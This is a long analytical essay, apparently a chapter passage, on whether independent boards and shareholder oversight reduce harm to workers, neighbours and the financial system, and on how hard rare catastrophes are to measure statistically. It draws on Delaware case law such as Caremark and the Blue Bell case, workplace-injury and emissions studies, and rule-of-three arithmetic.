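A chief executive usually has much of their wealth in the company's shares, and their career depends on the company. A shareholder with a little money in each of 500 companies loses little if one fails. Suppose one project earns $10 million for certain, and another has an even chance of earning $60 million or losing $20 million. The second earns $20 million on average, so diversified shareholders would choose it. A chief executive who would lose their job after a $20 million loss may prefer the first.

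*A Survey of Recent Evidence on Boards of Directors and CEO Incentives* describes two tests of whether managers behave this way. The first looks at American state laws that discouraged takeovers, which gave chief executives less reason to fear being replaced. After the laws passed, their companies made more acquisitions that reduced risk but were less profitable. The second looks at executives who pledge their shares as security for personal loans and so suffer more if the share price falls. Their companies took less risk after the pledge. When new regulations reduced the voting rights of pledged shares, executives pledged less and their companies took more risk.

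*Corporate Governance and Risk‐Taking* (John, Litov and Yeung, 2008) compared countries and also found that companies took more risk, and grew faster, where investors had better protection. One explanation they propose is that lenders, workers and governments, which have their own reasons to restrain a company, have less influence where shareholders have more. Some of these groups include people whom a disaster would hurt.

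Most of this risk is commercial. A drug company that funds twenty uncertain projects instead of one safe one takes more risk without endangering its neighbours. A good board's effect on outsiders depends on how careful the managers already were about dangers to outsiders.

Suppose the shareholders of the $100 billion company want it to spend $50 million a year on preventing a disaster, while society wants it to spend $1 billion. A lazy chief executive spends $20 million, and a board that monitors well raises this to $50 million. A chief executive who is afraid of being remembered for the disaster spends $200 million, and the same board cuts this to $50 million. The board has done its job for the shareholders in both cases, but it has made the public safer in the first and less safe in the second.

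Spending on safety is therefore as ambiguous as volatility and customer concentration: a rise and a fall could both be evidence of good monitoring.

Schwarcz (2015), in *Misalignment*, criticises financial regulation for leaving a gap between the interests of investors and those of the public. Many of the reforms after the 2008 crisis tried to align managers with investors, so that managers would avoid ventures that lose investors money on average. But a venture can be profitable for investors on average and still cost the public more than the investors gain.

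### Whether the owners' own ruin protects the public

Defenders of shareholder oversight can reply that a disaster would ruin the company too, so directors who protect the owners' investment also protect the public, at least up to the value $W$. This is often right for harms that a company can afford. By its 2013 annual report, BP had recorded charges of $42.7 billion for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, according to Armour and Gordon. They think BP agreed to set up a fund for the victims because the American government had hinted that it might refuse the company future drilling licences. A government that can take away a company's licences can threaten its owners with larger losses than a court would award.

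This gives owners of a large and profitable company a strong reason to prevent an oil spill. The reason is much weaker in the worked example, where the owners bear 1 per cent of the harm. They may bear even less, because Armour and Gordon point out that courts generally award compensation for physical harm but not for purely financial losses. If an accident closed a port for a year, the port's owner might have a claim, but thousands of distant businesses that lost trade would not.

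The protection also shrinks when a company is in trouble. If a competitor wiped out nine-tenths of the company's value, the owners' expected loss from a disaster would fall from $100 million a year to $10 million, but the danger to the public would stay the same. Shareholders with little left to lose may even welcome a dangerous gamble that could restore the company's value.

An oil spill may bankrupt the company that caused it, but when a large bank fails, the bankruptcy itself does much of the damage, because other banks and borrowers depend on that bank. Governments often rescue such banks to prevent this. The prospect of a rescue reduces the losses shareholders expect, which gives them less reason to be careful.

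### Investors who own the whole market

The other reply is that many shareholders invest through funds that hold shares in nearly every large company. A disaster at one company that damaged the whole economy would lower the value of their other shares, so they would bear part of the external harm. Writers on corporate governance call such investors universal owners.

Armour and Gordon illustrate this with a bank whose shares are worth $1 million. A manager owns half. Diversified investors own the other half, along with $100 million of shares in other companies. The manager can choose a strategy with a 90 per cent chance of earning $333,000 and a 10 per cent chance of destroying the bank. On average, this gains the bank's shareholders about $200,000, split equally between the manager and the diversified investors. But the bank's failure would reduce the value of all other companies by 10 per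 cent, costing the diversified investors $10 million, so a 10 per cent chance of failure gives them an expected loss of $1 million. After their $100,000 gain from the bank, they lose about $900,000 on average. They therefore want the bank to take less risk than its manager does, whereas diversified shareholders usually want more.

The same reasoning can change the answer in the worked example. An investor who owns an equal fraction of every company pays that fraction of the $1 billion precaution and receives the same fraction of the benefit to all shareholders. Halving the 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster is worth $1 billion a year to shareholders if the disaster would cost them $2 trillion in total. The company accounts for $100 billion of this, so other companies would have to lose $1.9 trillion, or 19 per cent of the $10 trillion of harm. An economic collapse might well do that. A disaster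 that mostly killed people in poor countries probably would not, and universal owners would then reject the precaution too.

Even when universal owners would benefit from more caution, directors cannot learn this from the share price. In the bank example, diversified investors who sell their bank shares still lose money if the rest of the market falls. They expect to lose $1 million without the shares and only $900,000 with them. Each investor is better off keeping the shares, so the share price rises as the bank becomes more dangerous. Tobin's Q would rise too, and a board that judged its work by the share price would think it was doing well.

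Universal owners would therefore have to vote or press the directors in person, which they can do only if they know about the danger. A founder who holds most of the votes can ignore them. Armour and Gordon cite research finding that banks with a controlling shareholder took more risk before the financial crisis.

To close the gap, Armour and Gordon propose making directors and executives of the largest banks personally liable for careless risk-taking that causes the bank heavy losses. Diversified shareholders would bring the claims, acting as a proxy for the public. Armour and Gordon are more confident about the problem than about this solution, and they do not extend it to other companies, where ordinary lawsuits work better. The liability also depends on the bank itself losing money, so it would not cover a company that harmed only outsiders and never had to pay for it.

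### What Delaware courts require of directors

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so that state's courts decide much of what their directors must do. Under the business judgment rule, those courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made honestly and with reasonable information, even if it turns out badly.

The rule that protects directors from lawsuits rests partly on the idea that shareholders want more risk than directors would otherwise take. William Allen, who headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, defended the rule in a 1996 case that Armour and Gordon discuss. He reasoned that directors gain little from a bold investment that succeeds. If they could owe the whole loss when one fails, even a small chance of liability would make them avoid risks that diversified shareholders want them to take.

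In the same year Allen decided *Caremark*, which gave its name to the duty of oversight. This duty requires directors to make an honest effort to set up a system that will bring serious problems to their attention. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* describes how later cases developed it. In 2006, *Stone v. Ritter* established that directors can breach the duty in two ways, by making no attempt to set up a reporting system or by having one and knowingly ignoring its warnings. Either counts as bad faith, so the clauses in many company charters that protect directors from paying for careless mistakes do not apply.

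Proving bad faith is hard. The *Caremark* opinion called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, as quoted in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* (2019).

The duty drew new attention after an outbreak of listeria, a food-borne bacterium, at Blue Bell, one of the largest American ice cream makers. Three people died in 2015. The company recalled all its products, closed its plants for a time and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran so short of cash that it had to accept new investment that reduced existing shareholders' stakes.

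A shareholder sued Blue Bell's directors, and a lower court dismissed the case because it read the complaint as saying that the company's safety controls had worked badly, which is not enough to sustain such a claim. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019). According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular process for discussing it and no rule about when managers should report problems, and warnings about contamination that managers received never reached the board. Managers had followed some food regulations, but Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports that the court did not accept this as evidence that the board was monitoring safety. The duty to monitor does not depend on a stock exchange listing, since Blue Bell was a private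 company, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* notes.

### Who can sue

The Blue Bell case was a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf for harm the directors did to it. The families of the people who died could sue Blue Bell for their own losses, but they could not enforce the directors' duty of oversight unless they owned shares. The court mentions the three deaths and then, "Less consequentially, but nonetheless important for this litigation", the stockholders' losses. The deaths mattered legally because the directors' alleged failure had damaged the company.

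The right to sue the directors normally belongs to the board, so a shareholder must first show that too many of its members could not judge the matter impartially. The lower court had found one fewer of these directors than the shareholder needed. The Supreme Court considered personal loyalty as well as formal ties, and it added W. J. Rankin to the count. Rankin was a retired chief financial officer who owed his career to the family that ran Blue Bell. The family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a university building after him.

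Shareholders also have a legal right to inspect the company's records before they sue. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the Blue Bell shareholder found the evidence this way. Living near a corroding tank does not give a person this right.

Blue Bell later agreed to a $60 million settlement with shareholders, which its insurers did not have to cover, according to Food Safety News' *Blue Bell’s insurance carriers do not have to pay* (2022). The settlement was more than three times the $17.25 million in criminal penalties that a federal court imposed for the contaminated shipments. The Justice Department's *Blue Bell Creameries Ordered to Pay $17.25 Million in Criminal Penalties* calls those penalties the largest ever to follow a conviction in a food safety case. In February 2026, at a Delaware trial about oversight at the company, former chief executive Paul Kruse testified that its leaders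 had regularly reviewed inspection reports, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026).

### Danger that breaks no law

Food safety was central to Blue Bell's business, and federal law regulated it. Delaware courts have been less willing to hold directors responsible for dangers that no law covers. After hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds in 2020 and used its updates to reach thousands of customers, shareholders sued the board for failing to oversee cybersecurity. The courts dismissed the claim because the shareholders had not shown bad faith. According to Stanford Law School's account of the case, Delaware has not held directors liable for failing to monitor a pure business risk unless they ignored warnings in bad faith or the company broke the law.

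Suppose the varnish factory's directors never ask about the tank. If a law requires yearly inspections and the factory skips them, a shareholder may have a case like the one against Blue Bell's board. If no law covers the tank, a court may treat it as an ordinary business risk. Directors are not allowed to knowingly let a company break the law, even for profit, but they can usually let it take lawful risks. Missing or outdated laws therefore weaken the directors' duty as well as the regulator's power.

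Telling directors about a risk does not ensure that they will act on it either. Suppose managers of the company worth $100 billion tell its board every quarter about the 1-in-1,000 chance, no law requires the $1 billion precaution, and the directors decide not to pay for it. The directors have probably met their duty, because they have a reporting system and made an informed decision.

The business judgment rule would usually also protect directors who paid for the precaution, provided they could explain how it served the company in the long run. Delaware law therefore leaves directors room to protect outsiders beyond what is profitable. In an ordinary company, though, shareholders who dislike the expense can elect other directors, and only some companies, such as public benefit corporations, have a legal purpose that includes other people's interests.

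Legislators can bring a danger within the duty of oversight by passing a law about it. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest AI models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Stanford Law School argues that directors of those companies who fail to oversee such risks now also fail to oversee compliance with a statute. The argument mainly concerns AI systems that improve themselves, and no court has yet ruled on whether the duty covers that danger.

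## Do independent directors reduce harm to workers, neighbours or the financial system?

Stricter oversight on behalf of shareholders can make outsiders safer or less safe, depending on how careful the managers already were. Theory cannot settle which happens more often, and few studies measure the harm itself. The most direct ones are about workplace injuries, and two of them reach opposite conclusions using the same wave of American board reform.

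### Injuries at work

Guo and Wang compared companies that the 2003 listing rules forced to adopt an independent majority with companies that already had one. The rate of injuries and illnesses at the affected companies' sites fell by 9 per cent, and the chance that a site broke the standards of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, fell by 17 per cent. Both falls are relative to the other companies' sites and are given as a percentage of the sample average. Safety also improved at companies that had to make their audit committees fully independent.

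According to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*, the study covers 377 parent companies from 1996 to 2008. The rules forced 88 of them, which ran nearly 1,600 sites, to change their boards. The other 289 ran more than 4,100 sites.

*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a paper from an accounting conference in January 2022, reports that injuries rose at companies that moved to independent boards.

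Each result has a plausible theory behind it. Guo and Wang assume that independent directors, whose careers depend on shareholders' approval, push safety spending towards the level that suits shareholders best. Because injuries fell, they infer that most managers had been spending less than that. According to the conference paper, outside directors might either stop short-sighted cuts to safety budgets or encourage them by pressing for higher earnings now. Its results favour the second possibility. Bowen and Taillard found that companies lost useful knowledge when they replaced insiders, which could also lead to more injuries.

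The studies also contradict each other about whether companies with more independent boards tie executives' pay to safety. Guo and Wang found that affected companies spent more on safety, relative to both assets and sales, and became more likely to include safety targets in the chief executive's pay. The conference paper found that companies whose boards became majority independent were less likely to tie executives' pay to safety. It also found fewer injuries at companies that used such targets. Together, its results suggest that the change in boards may have made workers less safe.

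### Why the studies might disagree

The companies that had to change their boards were already more dangerous in 2000 and 2001, when they had nearly 4.4 more cases of injury or illness a year per 100 full-time workers than the other companies, according to Safety+Health. This matters because recorded injury rates were falling across American industry.

Suppose the affected sites started at 12 cases per 100 workers and the others at 7.6. If better equipment then cut every site's rate by 20 per cent, the affected sites would improve by 2.4 cases and the others by 1.52. Difference-in-differences would give

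$$(9.6-12)-(6.08-7.6)=-0.88$$

With 1,600 affected sites and 4,100 others, the average starting rate would be about 8.8, so the rules would appear to cut the injury rate by 10 per cent. That is about the size of Guo and Wang's estimate, even though the rules did nothing in this example. Guo and Wang express their result as a share of the average rate, which suggests that they compared absolute changes, as this example does. Comparing percentage changes, or pairing sites that had similar injury rates before the reform, would show how much of the effect remains.

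This problem would make independence look better than it is, so it cannot explain why injuries rose in the other study. The choice of reform date might explain it. The conference paper dates the reform to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, while Guo and Wang use the listing rules of 2003. Some companies may have changed their boards early because the exchanges had published their proposals in 2002. OSHA also changed its rules on which injuries employers must record at the start of 2002, so a study that dates the reform to that year may mix the effects of the two changes. Running both analyses with both dates would test whether the choice of date matters.

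The studies could also disagree because they average differently. Guo and Wang's results describe sites, and one parent company may own many. If injuries fell by one case per 100 workers at each of one company's 90 sites, and rose by one at nine companies with a single site each, the average site would improve by 0.82 cases while the average company got worse by 0.8. A site-level study with only 88 affected parents could therefore depend heavily on a few very large ones, and giving each parent equal weight would show whether it does.

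Employers keep the injury records, so more honest reporting would raise the recorded rate even if no more workers were hurt, as with the violations that Eugster and colleagues counted. New directors who tie bonuses to a low injury rate would give managers a reason to leave injuries out. Guo and Wang have a partial check on this, because OSHA's inspectors, not the companies, decide what counts as a violation, but OSHA has used reported injury rates to choose some of the sites it inspects. Deaths are much harder to hide, but American private employers had only about one for every 860 non-fatal injuries in the years studied, so comparing deaths at 88 companies with deaths at the rest would tell us little.

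Two further tests would need no new injury data. First, if independence has a real effect, it should be larger at companies that appointed new directors than at those that only reclassified old ones. Second, companies describe executives' pay in public filings, so anyone could check which of the 88 companies added safety targets and which dropped them. At least one of the studies must be wrong about whether the typical company added or dropped them, unless the studies classify companies or pay contracts differently.

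For now Guo and Wang have the stronger case, because inspectors found fewer violations and companies reported fewer injuries. The gap in starting rates is still a serious reason for doubt.

### Which companies became safer

Guo and Wang found that the gains were concentrated at companies where long-term investors with a record of favouring employees held an above-median share of the stock. The gains were also larger at companies with a higher risk of labour lawsuits and at those with more media coverage, and smaller at companies with strong competitors or a strong labour union. They argue that competition and unions already limit how far managers can neglect safety, which leaves less for directors to correct.

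This pattern makes the result more credible, because a general fall in injuries at dangerous sites would not obviously be larger at companies with one kind of shareholder. However, patient investors might own companies that were improving anyway.

Independent directors need shareholders' votes, and they seem to have made workplaces safer mainly where the largest shareholders wanted this, either because safety was profitable in the long run or because those shareholders cared about employees. Workers' own wishes mattered only to the extent that shareholders shared them or that lawsuits or press coverage made them costly to ignore.

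Formal independence may also overstate how free directors are. A director who joined after the current chief executive took office may feel indebted to that person, even without a job or contract at the company. Researchers call a board with many such directors co-opted. *Board Co-Option and Workplace Safety* (Joo, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to safety at work. Co-option also offers another way to test the 2003 reform. If independence works by freeing directors from the chief executive, safety should have improved less where the chief executive helped pick the new directors.

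Directors' characteristics other than independence may also matter. A study of 266 companies from 2002 to 2011, described by Mendoza College of Business, found fewer accidents and injuries where boards had more women. The relationship was stronger when those women held powerful positions on important committees. Similarly, Eugster and colleagues found fewer safety violations at companies with more women on the board. Neither study shows that appointing women improves safety, because safer companies may recruit more widely.

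### Greenhouse gases

Unlike workers, most people harmed by the warming from a company's greenhouse gases have no contract with it, and its owners bear only a tiny part of the damage. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) compares the emissions of different kinds of American company, using Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data for 2007 to 2016.

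One study found that, in the EPA programme that covers the most companies, private companies not controlled by a private-equity fund emitted about a third less than comparable listed ones. Those controlled by such funds emitted about as much as listed ones. The study calls the first group "independent", but the term does not refer to their directors.

In the unadjusted data, the independent private companies emitted more than twice as much per dollar of revenue as the listed companies. The difference reverses once Shive and Forster compare companies in the same industry and state and adjust for features such as size and debt. These adjustments are reasonable, since a power station should not be compared directly with a publisher, but the finding is only as reliable as they are.

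Shive and Forster also had data on the boards of listed companies. One additional director was associated with about 7 per cent lower emissions. They had expected the reverse, because members of a small board might feel more personally responsible. They suggest that a larger board may have someone to spare for environmental matters. Whether the chief executive also chaired the board made no difference. They did not measure the share of independent directors, so their study cannot support claims about independence.

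Their results on shareholders are more relevant to the argument about universal owners. Emissions were about 10 per cent lower for every additional ten percentage points of a company's shares held by mutual funds. The funds may have pressed managers to emit less, or they may have preferred to buy cleaner companies, and the study cannot distinguish the two. Its results for different types of fund are also inconsistent. Actively managed funds are associated with lower emissions when Shive and Forster consider fund ownership by itself, but only index funds are when they add all their other measures.

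### Environmental violations

In *Corporate Governance and Corporate Illegality*, McKendall, Sanchez and Sicilian (1999) tested directly whether board composition was related to environmental violations. They recorded the make-up of the boards of 150 of the largest American manufacturers in 1983 and 1984, then counted the companies' environmental violations from 1985 to 1987. There were 2,076, of which 919 were serious enough to end in an order or a verdict.

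The share of inside directors had no significant relationship with violations, and neither did a chief executive who chaired the board, a lawyer on the board, or a committee for ethics, social responsibility or the environment. McKendall and her colleagues suggest that such committees, which may meet only a few times a year, are for show. The only board feature related to violations was the value of the shares that officers and directors owned. Companies where they owned more had more serious violations, perhaps because directors with a large stake are less willing to pay for compliance.

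McKendall and colleagues go too far in concluding that their study, together with two earlier ones, refutes the claim that companies with outsider-dominated boards break the law less. At a typical company with six serious violations, their estimates are compatible with ten more percentage points of outside directors being associated with anything from about 1.5 fewer violations to 0.6 more. For the committees, the range is from about two fewer to more than four more. Only 33 of the companies had a committee, so the data cannot rule out that a committee prevents a third of all serious violations, which would be a remarkable success.

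The study also defined "outside director" more loosely than is standard today. It included any director who had never managed the company or its subsidiaries, so a major supplier or the chief executive's brother would count. By this definition boards were two-thirds outsiders on average, and the study mostly compares boards with many outsiders to boards with slightly more.

Later work has not produced a clearer answer. Eugster and colleagues studied nearly twenty times as many companies and a much wider range of violations. They found more violations where more directors were independent, though independent directors did not necessarily cause them. Counting studies for and against would be misleading, because small studies that could not have detected an effect would count as evidence that there is none.

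### What directors have overseen before

Chen, De Silva and Slechten, in *Director appointments, boardroom networks, and firm environmental performance*, examine directors' records on other boards. They matched 2,877 American companies and 18,941 sites from 2000 to 2017 with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public EPA register in which factories report the toxic chemicals they release into air, water and land. They define a director's record as the share of sites under that person's oversight that released any toxic chemicals in the previous year.

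A bad pollution record barely hurts a candidate's chance of being appointed. A given candidate has a 1.9 per cent chance of joining a given company's board in a year, and a record one standard deviation worse lowers that chance by 0.04 percentage points. The chance falls much more, by 1.44 points, if the gap between the candidate's record and the company's is one standard deviation wider. Companies that release toxic chemicals therefore tend to appoint directors from other companies that do. They may be indifferent to pollution, or they may sensibly prefer people who understand the industry.

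Sites whose boards had cleaner records released less and recycled or treated a greater share of their waste. This could be because clean companies attract directors with clean records. To test for this, the researchers looked at companies whose own boards and records had not changed, but whose directors also sat on the boards of companies where conditions had changed. When those other companies became cleaner, so did the sites of the companies with unchanged boards. This is better evidence of influence than a simple comparison, since no new director joined, but a trend shared by the two companies, such as a new technology or a state law, could still produce the result.

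The measure counts a site that releases a pound of solvent as heavily against a director as one that releases a hundred tons. When Chen, De Silva and Slechten counted only sites whose releases exceeded the median for their industry, the effect of a bad record on appointments became too uncertain to distinguish from zero across all companies, though it remained among listed ones.

If the finding about sites is right, directors help reduce pollution by bringing knowledge from one company to another. That knowledge depends on where they have worked and what they have seen, which no test of formal independence measures.

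Chen, De Silva and Slechten also cite the 1999 study of manufacturers as evidence that directors with legal expertise improve environmental performance. That study predicted such an effect but did not find one.

### Scores for environmental performance

Many studies avoid these difficulties by using a score that a data company has already calculated. *Renewable Governance* (Dyck, Lins and colleagues, 2019) used a score from ASSET4, a database then owned by Thomson Reuters, to study 3,297 large listed companies in 41 countries from 2004 to 2015.

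In one study, researchers gave each company one point for each of six traditional features of good governance, including a majority of independent directors. Each additional point was associated with an environmental score about 3 per cent higher. The differences were larger for features meant to bring new thinking to the board. Scores were 7 per cent higher at companies where directors needed a majority of the votes cast to win a seat, and 14 per cent higher at companies with at least one woman on the board.

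In some countries, outside pressure forced companies to make these changes. In Canada, for example, a coalition of investors campaigned by letter and telephone for majority voting. Dyck and colleagues used such episodes for difference-in-differences comparisons and found gains of 10 per cent for majority voting and 8 per cent for appointing a woman. They had no comparable episode for independent majorities. The 3 per cent is also an average over six features, including equal voting rights and board size, so independence alone may have a larger effect or none.

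At family-controlled companies, neither the six features nor majority voting made any difference to the score. The researchers point out that a controlling family usually has enough votes to get its way whatever the board looks like.

These results are about a score, which may capture little of the harm a company does. ASSET4's analysts answer about 70 questions about each company, grouped under reducing emissions, using fewer resources and developing greener products. They draw on the company's annual and sustainability reports, campaign groups and the news. Thomson Reuters chose the questions partly because the data were available and partly because investors would find them important. One version that Dyck and colleagues used scores each question 1 or 0, averages the answers within each group, and then averages the three groups.

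Suppose the varnish factory has a 1 on four of ten questions about emissions, six of ten about resources and two of ten about products. Its score is

$$\frac{0.4+0.6+0.2}{3}=0.40$$

A new director then persuades the company to adopt an emissions policy, publish a recycling target and sell a varnish with a green label. If each of these changes one answer from 0 to 1, the score rises by a quarter to 0.50, a larger improvement than any of the reforms achieved, but the solvent still drains into the neighbours' wells. Researchers distinguish between "talk", which is what companies report and promise, and "walk", which is what they do.

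Even the questions about conduct lose most of the information. One is whether the company's greenhouse gas emissions, relative to sales, are below the median for its industry. A company just above the median and one at fifty times the median both get a 0. Half the companies in an industry get a 1 even if the whole industry is getting dirtier. ASSET4's own version of the score ranks companies against each other, so if every company halved its pollution, the ranks would not change.

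Much of the governance data in *Renewable Governance* comes from the same database as the environmental data, which creates a further problem. A company that publishes long, careful reports makes it easy for analysts to find evidence of both good governance and good environmental practice, so the two scores would rise together even if better boards led only to better reports. The result on women directors is less exposed to this problem because anyone can tell who sits on a board, and because Mendoza's injury study, which doesn't use such a score, is consistent with it.

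### Banks

Systemic risk is the part of a bank's failure that spreads to the rest of the financial system. Researchers usually estimate it from share prices, in one of three ways. Marginal expected shortfall is the average fall in a bank's shares on the market's worst days, often the worst 5 per cent. A measure called CoVaR compares how much the whole financial system could lose on a very bad day when the bank is in distress with how much it could lose when the bank is in its normal state. SRISK estimates how much money a bank would lack in a severe crisis:

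$$\text{SRISK}=kD-(1-k)(1-L)W$$

Here $D$ is the bank's debt, $W$ the market value of its shares, $L$ the fraction of that value it would probably lose in the crisis, and $k$ the share of its assets that it should fund with its owners' money. If a bank has debts of $900 billion and its shares, worth $100 billion, lose half their value, it has $50 billion of its owners' money left and $950 billion of assets. If $k$ is 8 per cent, it needs $76 billion of its owners' money, so it is $26 billion short.

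These measures keep the share-price movements shared with the market, which the usual measures of crash risk remove. But they still rely on investors' expectations, so if investors expect the government to rescue a bank, its shares fall less in a panic and the bank looks safer than it is. None of the three includes the jobs or homes that people lose when banks stop lending.

Deniz Anginer and three colleagues found in *Corporate governance of banks and financial stability* (2018) that banks with shareholder-friendly governance tend to pose more systemic risk and to be more likely to get into trouble themselves. The link was clearest for large banks and in countries with generous government protection for banks, as one would expect if the prospect of a rescue makes shareholders less careful.

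Shareholder-friendly governance means any arrangement that gives shareholders more power over managers, not just independent directors. The finding therefore does not show that adding an independent director makes a bank more dangerous, but it fits Armour and Gordon's warning about running banks for their share price.

### How much of the harm, and to whom

Only one of these studies, the one on injuries, found that independence itself benefits outsiders, and another study contradicts it. The benefit is moderate. If every private employer in the United States cut injuries by 9 per cent, there would be about 440,000 fewer a year, a large gain that the companies could see in their own records. If the company worth $100 billion cut its yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster by the same percentage, the chance would still be about 1 in 1,100, down from 1 in 1,000, and the expected loss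 to society would still be $9.1 billion a year, down from $10 billion. No study gives a reason to think the percentage would apply to such disasters.

Most of the harms discussed here also recur every year, and most of the people who suffer them have some way to put pressure on the company. Injured workers can claim compensation, join a union or talk to a reporter, and managers also lose out when a skilled worker is hurt. Neighbours of a chemical plant can look up its toxic releases in a public register. Regulators watch large banks closely because governments may have to pay for a rescue. In Guo and Wang's study, safety improved most where this kind of pressure reached the shareholders or directors. People who would be harmed by a disaster that has never happened do not know who they are and have no injury to sue over yet.

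Directors could also monitor injuries, because a site reports them every year and a board can see whether they are rising and set a target. Rare disasters provide no such yearly figure, and injury figures can look reassuring until a disaster happens. According to NACD, the Deepwater Horizon rig had gone seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work when it exploded and killed 11 people.

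## What can past records say about disasters that have not happened?

A company with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster will probably go a century without one. Researchers who study boards then have as little evidence of the risk as the company's directors do. This affects every measure the researchers use, including volatility.

### The trace a rare disaster leaves in share prices

Take a company whose yearly returns have a standard deviation $s$ of 30 per cent, and an average of zero to keep the arithmetic simple. Each year it also has a chance $p$ of 1 in 1,000 of a disaster that wipes out the shareholders, a return of minus 100 per cent. The square of its true volatility is

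$$\sigma^2=(1-p)s^2+p(1-p)\times 1^2 = 0.999\times 0.09+0.001\times 0.999\approx 0.0909$$

so $\sigma$ is about 30.2 per cent. The possibility of total ruin adds less than a fifth of a percentage point.

This is the true volatility, which allows for everything that could happen. Researchers can measure only what did happen, so the measured figure does not rise in a sample without the disaster. Even if it did, the extra 0.15 points would be hard to detect, because a year of daily returns gives an estimate of volatility with a standard error of about 1.3 points, nine times as much.

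Jiraporn and Lee estimated that independent directors cut total risk by about a quarter. If a board completely removed the danger of disaster from this company, the company's volatility would fall by half of 1 per cent. The estimated effect is about fifty times larger, so it has to come from ordinary business risk, whatever the directors did about disasters.

Measures of stock-price crashes are no better at detecting a small risk of disaster. A disaster would count as a crash in the year it happened, but Andreou and colleagues found that 23 per cent of listed American companies had a crash in 2019. A 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of disaster would add only a tenth of a percentage point to that rate.

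Investors might notice the danger in advance and pay less for the shares. If they know the exact chance of disaster, expect steady profits and discount them at 8 per cent a year, the danger lowers the company's value by about 1.2 per cent. A share with an annual volatility of 30 per cent moves by about 1.9 per cent on an ordinary day, so nobody could distinguish the effect of the danger from normal price movements, even if the market were perfectly informed.

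### What a clean record rules out

A researcher could ignore share prices and simply count disasters. If each company has a yearly chance $p$, and what happens in one year has no bearing on the next, the chance of seeing no disaster in $n$ company-years (one company observed for one year is one company-year) is $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to rule out any value of $p$ that would have made such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value that survives solves

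$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to minus 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is a 95 per cent upper limit.

Six companies, the number that signed the White House accord in September 2026, add up to 60 company-years in a decade. If none of them has a disaster in that time, the upper limit on each company's risk is 3/60, or 5 per cent a year. If the risk were that high, the chance of at least one disaster among the six in the next decade would be about 95 per cent. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 a year would take 3,000 company-years without a disaster, or 500 years for six companies.

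The upper limit is the highest risk consistent with the record, and the real risk may be far lower. But the record is also of little use for showing that it is lower. Sixty company-years without a disaster are 94 per cent likely if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 and 99.4 per cent likely if it is 1 in 10,000. An observer who initially thought the two risks equally plausible would be only 51 per cent confident in the lower one at the end of the decade.

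### How many company-years a test would need

Suppose a reform of boards halves the yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and researchers compare companies that reformed with companies that did not. They would normally accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting an effect when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one, which is called the power of the test. The number of company-years needed in each group is

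$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx\frac{7.85\times 0.0015}{0.0005^2}\approx 47{,}000$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the risks without and with the reform, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5 per cent test and the 80 per cent power.

Guo and Wang's injury study had 88 companies that the listing rules forced to change. Researchers would have to follow a reformed group of that size for more than 500 years, by which time they would have counted about 47 disasters in one group and 23 or 24 in the other. If each disaster did $10 trillion of harm, the disasters needed for this evidence would have done about $700 trillion in total.

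It is also generous to assume that the reform halved the risk. If it cut the risk by 9 per cent, as Guo and Wang found for injuries, each group would need about 1.85 million company-years. Difference-in-differences needs more data than a simple comparison because chance affects the figures both before and after the reform. Detecting a halving with that method would take about 110,000 company-years for each group in each period.

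This arithmetic is less discouraging for dangers that many companies share. Eugster and colleagues had 2,844 companies in their sample. If half had reformed, each half would reach about 47,000 company-years in 33 years. If each company had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the sample would produce nearly three a year. Comparing the two halves doesn't work when only a handful of companies can cause the disaster.

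### Pooling industries and decades

Researchers short of data usually look for more, from other industries or earlier decades. This helps less than the number of extra company-years suggests.

Some of the added companies may be unable to cause a disaster. If 294 publishers are added to the six companies and all 300 go ten years without a disaster, the rule of three puts the average risk below 1 in 1,000 a year. That still allows 0.3 disasters a year across the 300 companies. If publishers cannot cause any, the six could account for all of them, at a risk of 5 per cent a year each, which is the same limit as before the publishers were added.

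Combining companies that are dangerous in different ways can also make a reform's effect harder to detect, because the reform may help with one danger and not another. Suppose independent audit of maintenance records halves the risk at chemical plants and does nothing at drug companies. A sample split evenly between the two would show a reduction of 25 per cent. Researchers would need about 220,000 company-years in each group to detect it, nearly five times as many as if they studied chemical plants alone.

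Records from earlier decades reflect equipment, rules and habits that companies may since have replaced. A refinery's record from the 1970s mostly shows how the refinery operated then, and a company whose product is five years old has no older records of that product.

The formulas also treat every company-year as a separate trial. Suppose all six companies rely on the same component, and a flaw in it would affect all of them or none. Ten years without a disaster then count as ten trials instead of sixty, and the upper limit on the risk rises from 5 per cent to about 26 per cent a year.

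Disasters are too rare to provide enough data, so a board or a researcher has to look at something that happens more often. Injuries are the obvious choice, but experience in the oil industry has shown that injury records can be a poor guide to the risk of disaster.

### A record injury rate at Texas City

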